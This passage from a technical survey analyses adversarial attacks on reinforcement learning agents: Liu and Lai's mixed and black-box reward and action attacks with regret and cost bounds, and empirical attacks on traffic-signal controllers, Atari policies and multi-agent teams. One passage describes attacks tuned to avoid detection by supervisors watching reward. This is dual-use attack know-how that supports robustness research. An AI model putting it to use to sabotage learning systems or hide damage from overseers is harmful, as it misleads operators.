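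Some learners appear to do much better than BARBAR-RL. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a single-agent algorithm whose regret in tabular environments is of order $\sqrt{T} + C$. The algorithm doesn't need $C$ as an input, because it runs several copies of a learner, each assuming a different amount of corruption, and gradually identifies which copies are reliable. An attack with cost $\sqrt{T}$ would leave the regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ and so fail, which seems to contradict Theorem 8.

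The two results are compatible because Wei and colleagues count the largest change to any action in any state in each episode, whereas Liu and Lai count only the changes the attacker actually makes.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per round for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting, and the mixed attack reduces the reward for cooperating to 0. This is a reduction of 0.5 in every round, so $C$ is 500,000 over a million rounds. The agent learns to defect and earns 400,000 less than it would by always cooperating, which is within the guarantee. If its regret in the post-attack game is 1,000, it cooperates at most 10,000 times, and the attacker's cost is at most 11,000.

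A learner with low regret in every genuine game also has low regret in the post-attack game, so improving the algorithm cannot remove this weakness. To resist the mixed attack, a learner would have to learn slowly in some genuine game that looks just like an attacked one.

Wei and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff for robustness under their own measure. One of their base learners takes an assumed corruption level $\theta$ as an input and has regret of order $\sqrt{SAT} + S^2A + SA\theta$, leaving out factors of $H$ and logarithms. With three states, two actions and a million episodes, the first term is about 2,400. Setting $\theta$ to 10,000 adds 60,000, even if nobody attacks.

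Researchers have also built robust learners for games under different assumptions from Liu and Lai's. Tsuchiya and colleagues cover one-step general-sum games in which each player sees the payoff that each of its actions would have earned. Under the mixed attack, their measure of payoff corruption grows linearly, as Wei and colleagues' does. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) uses the same corrupted setting for two-player zero-sum games. It distinguishes four kinds of regret, calculated from either the prescribed or the actual strategies and either the true or the observed payoffs.

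In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study how to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium of a multi-step Markov game from a stored dataset after an adversary has modified a fraction $\epsilon$ of it. They prove a limit on how well any learner can do and give algorithms that nearly reach it.

A log of play under the mixed attack would be hard for such methods to handle. In the cooperate-or-defect game, the attacker might falsify only 1% of the records, but these would include every record of an agent cooperating. The environment never received those actions, so there is no true record of their outcomes for a learner to recover.

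None of these algorithms covers online learning in general-sum Markov games. Liu and Lai attack learners in that setting and leave defences to future work.

### Searching for a target first

The black-box attacker has a reward function $R_\dagger$ but no target policy, so in Liu and Lai's attack it spends the first $\tau$ episodes looking for one. The agents have no influence on the game during this exploration phase. In each episode, the attacker proceeds as follows.

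1. From its records so far, it computes an upper and a lower estimate of the total $R_\dagger$ available after each joint action in each state and step. The estimates are far apart for joint actions it has rarely tried.
2. It sends the environment the joint action with the highest upper estimate, whatever the agents chose.
3. It records its own reward $r_\dagger$ and the next state, and gives every agent a reward of 1.
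4. It keeps the policy for which the upper and lower estimates are closest.

After the exploration phase, the attacker applies the mixed attack with the policy it has kept as the target. (The paper's formula for this phase leaves the agents' actions unchanged. This seems to be a misprint, because the text says that the rule is the same as in the mixed attack.)

The constant reward of 1 keeps the agents from learning anything they would later have to unlearn. V-learning's initial estimates are based on a reward of 1 at every remaining step, so rewards of 1 don't change them. However, an agent could easily notice when its reward drops to 0.1 or 0 after being exactly 1 at every step for thousands of episodes.

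Unlike V-learning, the attacker has to explore joint actions, so it faces the curse of multiagents. Lemma 1 states that, with probability at least $1 - 5\delta$, the policy it finds falls short of the best one by at most

$$2H^2S\sqrt{\frac{2A\log(2SAH\tau/\delta)}{\tau}}$$

per episode, where $A$ is the number of joint actions. The black-box attacker therefore has a harder learning problem than any of its victims.

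### How long to explore

Theorem 9 bounds the whole attack when the agents use V-learning. With $\iota = \log(mHSAK/\delta)$, the expected regret loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss2}] \le H\tau + \frac{40m}{R_{\min}}\sqrt{H^9ASK\iota} + 2H^2SK\sqrt{\frac{2A\iota}{\tau}}.$$

The first term is the loss during exploration, the second is the loss while the agents learn the target, and the third arises because the target is imperfect.

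Longer exploration increases the first term and reduces the third. Ignoring constants, these terms are $\tau$ and $K/\sqrt{\tau}$. They are equal when $\tau^{3/2} = K$, or $\tau = K^{2/3}$. The total loss is then of order $K^{2/3}$. The table shows three choices of $\tau$ for $K$ = 10 million, again ignoring constants.

| Length of exploration | Loss while exploring | Loss from an imperfect target | Sum |
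|---|---|---|---|
| $K^{1/2}$, about 3,200 | 3,200 | 178,000 | 181,000 |
| $K^{2/3}$, about 46,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 | 93,000 |
| $K^{3/4}$, about 178,000 | 178,000 | 24,000 | 202,000 |

The theorem's second term adds only about $\sqrt{K}$, or 3,200, in each row. A gray-box attacker has no other loss, so its total loss grows like $\sqrt{K}$. At 10 million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is about 15 times $\sqrt{K}$, and at a trillion episodes it is 100 times $\sqrt{K}$.

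The attack cost has the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}] \le 2mH\tau + \frac{80}{R_{\min}}\sqrt{H^5ASK\iota},$$

so it too is of order $K^{2/3}$ for this choice of $\tau$. The proof bounds the deviations of one agent at a time. Adding up the agents gives another factor $m$ in the second term, which the theorem omits, but this does not affect how the cost grows with $K$.

V-learning's final policy combines policies from the whole run, including the exploration phase, when the agents had learned nothing. This phase is about 0.5% of a run of 10 million episodes. The final policy's shortfall under $R_\dagger$ is of order $K^{-1/3}$, so it tends to zero as $K$ grows.

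At realistic sizes, the constants make these guarantees uninformative. For Liu and Lai's experiment with three recycling robots, Lemma 1 implies that after 46,000 episodes of exploration, the attacker's target falls short by at most about 50 per episode, with 95% probability. But the shortfall can never exceed 6 per episode, or 1 for each of the 6 steps.

### Other ways to attack an unknown environment

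Liu and Lai's attacker can explore efficiently because it controls the agents' actions. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, U2, changes only rewards, so it has to induce the learners to explore. U2 faces $L$ learners in sequence, each running for $T$ steps, and gathers data from the first few.

During exploration, U2 replaces each reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss. All actions are then equally good, but the noise prevents the learner from being sure of this, so a competent learner keeps trying them all. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it must by considering two other environments, in which one action in one state is slightly better or slightly worse. A learner that had hardly tried this action couldn't tell the environments apart, and would choose wrongly in one of them. The guaranteed number of tries grows with the square of the learner's accuracy, so a learner that is ten times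 as accurate provides about a hundred times as much data. A constant reward of 1 would not work as well, because without noise the learner could conclude early that all actions are equally good.

U2 explores until it can find reward changes that work in every environment consistent with its data and exceed those of the best white-box attack by at most a chosen margin. A smaller margin lengthens exploration but lowers the attack cost afterwards. The number of learners U2 uses for exploration grows only like $\log L$, so the average cost per step tends to zero as both $L$ and $T$ grow.

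Rangi and colleagues object that U2 dedicates entire learners to exploration, so it cannot work with a single learner and its cost is linear in $T$. When rewards are unbounded, their attacker estimates only the rewards, not the transition probabilities, and gives a deviating learner a reward so low that even the best possible future could not make up for it. Against $L$ learners, this attack's total cost is of order $L\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and it avoids U2's $T \log L$ exploration cost. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker cannot impose such a penalty, so the mixed attack replaces the action instead.

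Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give a two-stage black-box attack for one learner in a linear environment with rewards between 0 and 1. Unlike the mixed attack, it sometimes changes the rewards of target actions. These changes total at most $HT_1$, where $T_1$ sets the length of the first stage, so they stay sublinear if $T_1$ does. Because the attack changes only rewards, its guarantee covers only states where its estimates are accurate enough to certify that the attack will work.

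### Experiments against V-learning

Liu and Lai tested their attacks on V-learning agents, setting the number of episodes to 10 million. The first experiments use the two-agent, three-state game from the proof of Theorem 2 and compare the mixed attack with the two white-box attacks, the $d$-portion attack on actions and the $\eta$-gap attack on rewards. The plots cover the first million episodes.

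In the first case, the attacker wants both agents to defect in every state, which no fixed rule can achieve efficiently by changing only actions or only rewards. The mixed attack's loss and cost grew sublinearly with the number of episodes, while those of the two white-box attacks grew linearly.

In the second case, the target is for both agents to cooperate in states 1 and 2 and defect in state 3. All three attacks worked, and each had a loss and a cost below 12,000 after a million episodes. The agents made 4 million choices in that time, so they deviated from the target in at most 0.3% of them.

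The second target is easy because it is already a Nash equilibrium of the game without an attack. The attacker only has to steer the agents from an equilibrium where each earns 2 per episode to one where each earns 1.91. The target's smallest reward is 0.9, compared with 0.1 in the first case, so Theorem 8's bounds are one-ninth as large.

The other experiment compares the gray-box and black-box attacks on the three recycling robots. With a high battery, a robot can wait, which gives a mean reward of 0.4, or search for empty cans. Each searching robot gets 0.2 plus an equal share of 0.9, so three searchers get 0.5 each. With a low battery, a robot gets 0.2 or 0.3. Searching drains the battery with probability 0.3 during the day (the first three steps of an episode) and 0.7 at night (the last three). One attacker wants to maximise the first robot's reward, and another wants to minimise the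 rewards of the other two.

Liu and Lai report that, for both goals, loss and cost grew sublinearly over 10 million episodes under both attacks, and that the black-box attack nearly matched the gray-box one. The cost stayed below 9 million in all four runs, or less than 1 per episode out of a possible 36. The loss plots run up to 7 million for the gray-box attack and 1 million for the black-box attack. They presumably show different losses, with the gray-box plots counting deviations (up to 18 per episode) and the black-box plots showing regret (up to 6 per episode).

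The robots' rewards can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that the theory assumes, because they have Gaussian noise and a robot that searches alone has a mean reward of 1.1. The results suggest that the attacks tolerate some departure from this range.

Small simulations like these can show how loose the bounds are. For the second target in the three-state game, the proof of Theorem 9 gives an upper bound of about 5.7 million deviations by the two agents in a million episodes, which is more than the number of choices they make. They actually deviated over 400 times less often than that. But a finite run can't establish that a loss is sublinear, since a curve that flattens over a million episodes may still rise steadily afterwards. The experiments also all use the same learning algorithm.

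The small size of the games matters more for the black-box attack than for the gray-box one. The gray-box attacker gives each agent a separate bandit problem in each state and step, and these problems do not get harder as the number of agents grows. The black-box attacker has to learn the whole game. With ten robots instead of three, there would be 1,024 states and 1,024 joint actions. By Lemma 1, ignoring logarithms, the attacker would need about 2 million times as many exploration episodes for the same guarantee.

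## How much the attacker's knowledge mattered in experiments

Liu and Lai's theorems concern agents that keep their estimates in tables. In their simulations, the black-box attack nearly matched the gray-box one, but those games had only a few states. Other researchers have compared how attackers with different amounts of knowledge perform against neural-network agents.

In most of these experiments, the researchers train the agents, freeze their networks and then attack by falsifying what the agents observe. Of the experiments below, only those of Xu and colleagues target an agent while it learns, and none targets a whole group of learning agents.

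### False reports at a traffic junction

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, gave attackers with different knowledge the same limit on manipulation. In their simulation of a real four-way junction in Cologne, a neural network chooses every ten seconds which lanes get a green light. Vehicles report by radio the queue length and the front vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes, so the network receives 16 numbers. The researchers trained the network with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and froze it before the attacks.

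The attacker is on one of the four approaches and adds false vehicles to the reported queues in its two lanes. It cannot remove real vehicles or alter the reports from other approaches. The limit was 10 false vehicles per lane in some runs and 20 in others. The table shows the average waiting time in seconds. A dash means the comparison covered only the lower limit.

| Attacker | What it knows | Up to 10 per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
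|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Adds a random number of vehicles | Nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Always adds the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Trains a copy of the controller | Reports from its own approach, and the lights | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Trains a copy of the controller | All reports, and the lights | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| White-box, false vehicles only | The controller's network | 17.0 | – |
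| White-box, may change all 16 numbers | The controller's network | 56.4 | – |

The two white-box results come from a separate set of runs, in which the attacker that saw only its own approach reached 16.4 seconds.

Apart from random inflation, every attacker in the table that was limited to false vehicles caused waits of 15.4 to 17.5 seconds at the lower limit. Another attacker, which used its copy of the controller to pick critical moments, interfered in 4% of decisions and caused no extra delay. The copy trained on one approach predicted 79% of the controller's choices, compared with 99% for the copy trained on all the reports, but the waits caused by the two attacks differed by about 1.5 seconds at most. Saleh and colleagues tested whether these attacks were equivalent to within 2 seconds and could not confirm it at either limit.

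Knowledge added so little because the attacker had almost nothing to decide. The controller gives more green time to longer queues, and the attacker can only make its two queues look longer, so its best move is nearly always to add as many vehicles as allowed. The attacker that used a copy of the controller mostly did the same. At the lower limit on added vehicles, the attacked approach's share of green time rose from 46% to 66%. Vehicles on the other approaches waited 14.8 seconds instead of 3.2, while those on the attacker's own approach waited slightly less than before. Having a copy did let the attacker choose between delaying traffic generally and favouring its own lanes. It also interfered in 77% of decisions instead of all of them.

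Removing the restriction to false vehicles more than tripled the white-box attacker's damage. The wait rose to 56 seconds, longer than the 38.9 seconds under a simple fixed timer. None of the restricted attackers made the wait longer than it was under the fixed timer. At this junction, the limits on what the attacker could change therefore mattered more than what it knew.

However, the unrestricted attacker also had a larger budget, which weakens the comparison. It had the same limit on each number but could change 16 of them instead of 2, in either direction, so its total budget was up to eight times as large. The researchers also didn't test an unrestricted attacker without knowledge of the network, and such an attacker might have done much worse than 56 seconds.

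The main results also come from one controller at one junction. When the researchers trained five more controllers in the same way, the attack that used only reports from its own approach raised the average wait to between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds at the lower limit, compared with 15.4 seconds for the main controller. The choice of controller therefore mattered at least as much as whether the attacker was well informed or uninformed. The attack still worked when the researchers raised or lowered the traffic by 20%.

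A controller that kept learning might respond differently, because the rewards in this simulation depend on the true traffic. It would get less reward for serving queues that don't exist and might learn to give less weight to reports from that approach.

### When the attacker can change thousands of numbers

Knowledge helped much more in an Atari game, where the attacker could slightly change every pixel. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attack methods in both white-box and black-box conditions. The white-box attacker knows the trained policy's network, the algorithm that trained it and the environment. The black-box attacker knows nothing about the policy but can play the game without interference. It uses this access to train a substitute policy, designs changes to fool the substitute, and relies on the same changes fooling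 the real policy.

AAT, the paper's own method, uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to choose each change based on the earlier ones. The table shows the score in the game Breakout under five of the nine methods, averaged over four policies trained with different algorithms. The average without an attack is about 395.

| Attack method | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 36 | 124 |
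| Gradient attack at selected moments (S-T) | 54 | 69 |
| Attack guided by a deceptive policy (TSGE) | 20 | 60 |
| Attack generated by a trained network (AdvRL-GAN) | 28 | 45 |
| AAT | 7 | 23 |

The white-box version of all nine methods did more damage against each of the four policies, but the size of the gap depended on the method. FGSM removed 91% of the score with full access and 69% without it, while AAT removed 98% and 94%. FGSM uses the network's gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the input. Without full access, it has to use a substitute network, whose gradient is different, so it fell from fifth place among the nine methods to last.

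The black-box and white-box labels are less useful for comparing different methods. The black-box version of AAT did more damage than the white-box versions of seven of the other eight methods.

The Atari attacker could change thousands of pixels, but most small changes had little effect, so it helped to know which ones mattered. The attacker at the junction could change only two numbers, and only one direction of change was useful. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, although they also differ in the task and the measure of damage.

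Access to good examples, which neither label describes, mattered even more than access to the policy. AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks. In the game Seaquest, one policy scored 2,385 without an attack, 360 when AAT had learned from recordings in which FGSM had removed more than 80% of the score, and 2,326 when the recordings showed random changes. In Qbert, the corresponding scores were 17,891, 237 and 5,021.

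### Choosing which agents to attack

An attacker facing a team of agents also has to decide which agent to mislead. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents AdapAM, a method built around this choice. The attacker sees the team's observations and actions but not its networks, and trains copies of the agents by imitation. At each step, a learned rule selects one agent and the action that would hurt the team most, and the attacker alters that agent's observation to induce the action.

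The researchers tested AdapAM on trained teams in four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. They compared it with four other attacks, some of which need more access. They did not run a white-box version, so the experiments do not measure how much AdapAM loses by not seeing the networks. The table averages the team's win rate over the six tasks that a team can win or lose.

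| Attack | Access or control | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.0% |
| AdapAM | Reads observations and actions, and misleads one agent at a time | 8.3% |
| Random changes | Changes every agent's observations without using any knowledge | 7.5% |
| Selected key agents | Uses the team's value function | 15.3% |
| Direct control | Controls the actions of one fixed agent | 23.0% |
| White-box attack on a fixed agent | Uses the network of one fixed agent | 29.0% |

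The white-box attack did the least damage, but the attacks also differ in how they choose their victims, so this result doesn't show that access to the networks is useless. An attacker with full access to an unimportant agent may achieve less than one that can mislead whichever agent matters most at that moment.

Random changes worked as well as AdapAM, but they were much larger in total. The largest change to any number in an observation averaged 0.35 for the random attack and 0.14 for AdapAM, and the random attack changed every agent's observations. In the battle with 27 agents, the largest changes for each agent add up to about 10.5 per step for the random attack, about 55 times the 0.19 for AdapAM. The random changes were also the easiest to detect. A detector of unusual actions had an F1 score of 0.82 to 0.92 against them and 0.36 to 0.71 against AdapAM. The F1 score combines missed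 attacks and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

AdapAM's black-box label also understates what its attacker can do, because the attacker can take over the selected agent's actions while developing the attack, which many real attackers could not do.

Andam and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, varying what the attacker could read while holding the limit on each change constant. They tested five attackers: one with the policy's weights, one that saw observations and actions, one that saw only observations, one that could alter observations without reading them, and one that added random noise. The fourth pushes the agents' observations in unrelated directions, so that the agents disagree about their surroundings.

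In six of the ten tasks in which agents collect food on a grid, the attacker that saw only observations or the one that altered them without reading them matched or beat the attacker that imitated the policy. In two of the six StarCraft battles, the attacker that saw only observations came close to the white-box attacker. The attacker that could not read anything was often as effective as the attacker that imitated the policy in the food and warehouse tasks, but did little better than random noise in three of the StarCraft battles.

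Reading the observations helped most when the attacker could attack only some of the team's agents. The attacker can then target the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from their teammates' observations, since these probably contain the information the team shares. When Andam and colleagues added this selection rule to the attack that otherwise reads nothing, the team's return fell by a further 11.5% of its normal level on average in the food tasks and by about 6% in the other two groups.

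### More compromised agents

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varies the number of attacked agents but keeps the attacker's knowledge fixed. The white-box attacker uses the trained policies and an estimate of future safety costs to choose bad actions for the compromised agents, taking into account how the other agents will try to compensate. The paper also tests random noise, which uses no knowledge, under the same limit on each change.

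The table shows the total safety cost per episode in a robot-hand task with six agents, for teams trained with four algorithms. The researchers chose the compromised agents at random.

| Training algorithm | No attack | Noise, 3 agents | White-box, 1 agent | White-box, 2 agents | White-box, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
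| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

With three compromised agents, random noise caused as much safety cost as the white-box attack for two of the algorithms, so the attacker's knowledge added almost nothing to the damage. For the other two, random noise caused almost no extra safety cost, so the attacker needed that knowledge to do damage.

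The attacker's knowledge made the attack harder to notice. With three compromised agents, the white-box attack left the team's reward slightly above its normal level for all four algorithms, while noise lowered it by 3% to 8%. A supervisor who watched only the reward might notice the noise but not the white-box attack.

The extra safety cost was 1.6 to 3.2 times as large when the attacker compromised three agents instead of one. The paper's quadratic upper bound allows a factor of nine. Larger changes to the observations did not always do more damage. With two or three compromised agents, changes of intermediate size did the most damage to one of the teams.

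### Changing rewards during learning

Xu and colleagues attack a single agent by changing some of its rewards while it learns. They compared three strategies for their fully black-box attacker in eight simulated control tasks, with six deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The uniform strategy changes rewards at random moments. The evasion strategy picks a random action for each state and lowers the reward when the agent does something similar. The inducing strategy also picks a random action for each state, but lowers the reward when the agent does something different from it.

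The table shows results for one task, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop using the TD3 algorithm. Each figure is the true performance of the best policy the agent found, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, the average was about 3,500.

| Largest share of rewards changed | Uniform | Evasion | Inducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
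| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

All three strategies start with the same knowledge, so the difference between 3,021 and 23 comes entirely from how they use the budget. Random and maximum inflation differed in the same way at the traffic junction. The strategies sometimes failed in a simulated lunar landing task with one of the algorithms.

They also tested how much extra knowledge would help the attacker. In a swimming task, an agent trained with PPO earned an average reward of 30.1 per episode during training. An earlier attack by Sun and colleagues, which requires knowing the learning algorithm, lowered this to 25.5. The evasion strategy lowered it to 14.8 without that knowledge. When the evasion strategy used a moderately good policy in place of random actions, the average fell to 7.1, and with an expert policy it fell to −2.2.

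The last three figures come from the same strategy under the same limits, so they isolate the effect of knowledge. An attacker who knew how to do the task well did about twice as much damage as one who did not. Knowing the learning algorithm seems to have mattered less, but that comparison is weaker because Sun and colleagues' attack also differs in other ways. The result fits Liu and Lai's classification of attackers by their knowledge of the game, although it comes from one task and one algorithm.

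These attackers had larger budgets than Liu and Lai allow. In the hopping task, a single change could be as large as 25, while the best policies earn about 4 per step. In the swimming task, typical changes could be up to 1 per step, while a good policy earns about 0.12.

### Comparing these scores with Liu and Lai's measures

The studies use different scores, and none reports target-policy loss, regret loss or cumulative cost in Liu and Lai's form.

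| Study | Victim | Damage | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | One finished controller | Average waiting time | False vehicles per lane at each decision |
| He and colleagues | Finished policies, mostly of single agents | Game score | Size of each change to an observation |
| Chen and colleagues | Finished teams | Team reward and win rate | Size of each change, and share of steps attacked |
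| Andam and colleagues | Finished teams | Team reward and episode length | Size of each change, and number of agents attacked |
| *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Finished teams | Safety cost, while preserving reward | Size of each change, and number of agents attacked |
| Xu and colleagues | One learning agent | True performance of the best policy learned, or average reward during training | Number and size of changed rewards |

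Loss1 requires a fixed target policy, and only the inducing strategy of Xu and colleagues has one. In tasks with a small set of actions, the attacker lowers the reward exactly when the agent departs from the randomly chosen action, so Loss1 is the number of departures. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the agents rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training.

Loss2 is easier to approximate, since most of the damage scores could serve as the attacker's own reward. But Loss2 evaluates the agents' policies in the original game, and an attack on a finished policy leaves that policy unchanged, so the comparison only makes sense if it scores the agents' behaviour under attack instead. It also requires knowing the best result the attacker could have achieved, which most of the studies do not establish. Win rates are an exception, because the attacker's best possible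 result is to make the team lose every time. If the attacker scores 1 for each loss, its average shortfall is the team's win rate, or about 0.08 per episode for AdapAM. At the junction, the unrestricted attacker's result shows that waits of at least 56.4 seconds are possible, so the white-box attacker limited to false vehicles fell at least 39 seconds short.

In the swimming task, replacing the random actions with an expert policy lowered the agent's total reward over 600 training episodes by about 10,000. Before any rescaling of rewards, the attacker's regret fell by the same amount, because the best possible result for the attacker cancels out when comparing the two attacks.

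Liu and Lai's cost formula counts changed actions and rewards but not changed observations, so it would give every attack on a finished policy here a cost of zero. If changed observations also count, the cost grows in proportion to time. At the junction, an attacker that always adds ten false vehicles to each of two lanes adds 20 every ten seconds, or 7,200 an hour, for as long as it wants the delays to last. Under this broader count, attacks on finished policies cannot be efficient in Liu and Lai's sense, whatever the attacker knows, unless the policy already does what the attacker wants.
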